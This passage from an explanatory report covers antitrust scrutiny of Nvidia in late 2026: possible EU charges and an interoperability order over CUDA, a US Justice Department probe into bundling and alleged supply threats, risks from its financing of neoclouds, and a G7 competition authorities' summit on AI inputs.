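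Berkani's staff can end the investigation by proposing to close the case or by sending Nvidia a statement of objections, which sets out formal charges. Nvidia would then reply in writing and at a hearing, and a separate board would decide. The maximum fine is 10 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or about $21.6 billion based on Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year to January 2026.

An order to change Nvidia's conduct could matter more than a fine. European law sometimes requires a dominant company to help rivals' products work with its own, although making popular software is not an abuse of dominance. In 2007 an EU court upheld a decision that made Microsoft give competing server makers the information they needed to connect to Windows. A similar order might require Nvidia to drop its ban on translating compiled CUDA code.

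### The American investigation

The US Justice Department was still conducting a broader investigation of Nvidia's investments and sales practices in late October 2026, alongside its questions about Groq and Hugging Face, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Stan and Hess, 2026).

According to 2024 press reports based mainly on unnamed sources, rivals alleged that Nvidia pressed cloud companies to buy several of its products together and charged more for networking equipment if a customer wanted AMD's or Intel's chips. Officials were reportedly also concerned that Nvidia penalised buyers who did not use its chips exclusively.

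Jonathan Ross, Groq's founder, made the most specific public allegation. He told The Wall Street Journal in February 2024 that customers were afraid to be seen meeting Groq, because Nvidia might then deliver their chips late. Ross was a competitor repeating what customers had told him, and he has worked for Nvidia since the Groq deal. The threat is plausible in a shortage, when delaying one customer's order costs the seller nothing. It would also leave little evidence in a contract, and a delayed customer couldn't easily tell punishment from an ordinary shortage.

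Nvidia replied in 2024 that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever product suits them best. Huang said the company tried to allocate its chips fairly. In October 2026 Nvidia and the Justice Department both declined to comment on the investigation, but the department added that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. This suggests that the government's interest in faster AI development may influence the case, though in which direction is unclear.

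The department had not sued Nvidia over this conduct by early December 2026. If it does, it will need evidence of threats, penalties or conditions, since American law rarely requires a monopolist to make its product compatible with rivals' products. Switching costs could still help prove market power. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the Supreme Court accepted that a company might exploit customers who had already bought its machines, because replacing the machines would be expensive.

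Nvidia's financing has added to its legal risk. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported at the end of August that its support for neoclouds could expose it to an antitrust lawsuit. A guarantee and a software advantage are hard to challenge separately, but a court could consider their combined effect on a customer. A neocloud that needs Nvidia's guarantee to borrow, and whose tenants' code runs only on CUDA, has two reasons not to buy AMD's chips, and a discount from AMD would address only one of them.

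### The G7 summit

France's competition authority and the economy ministry's competition department hosted the G7 summit on inputs to AI on 4 December 2026, according to Autorité de la concurrence's *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026). Competition authorities and government representatives attended.

According to Autorité de la concurrence, the G7 competition authorities discussed concentrated control of crucial inputs and barriers to entry at a summit in Rome in October 2024, and adopted a joint statement on protecting competition in AI. The European Commission also took part. The G7 can't fine a company or block a merger, so any action against Nvidia still depends on the national authorities and the Commission. Meetings like these can help them share findings and avoid conflicting orders, which matters because Nvidia sells the same chips and software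 in all of their countries.
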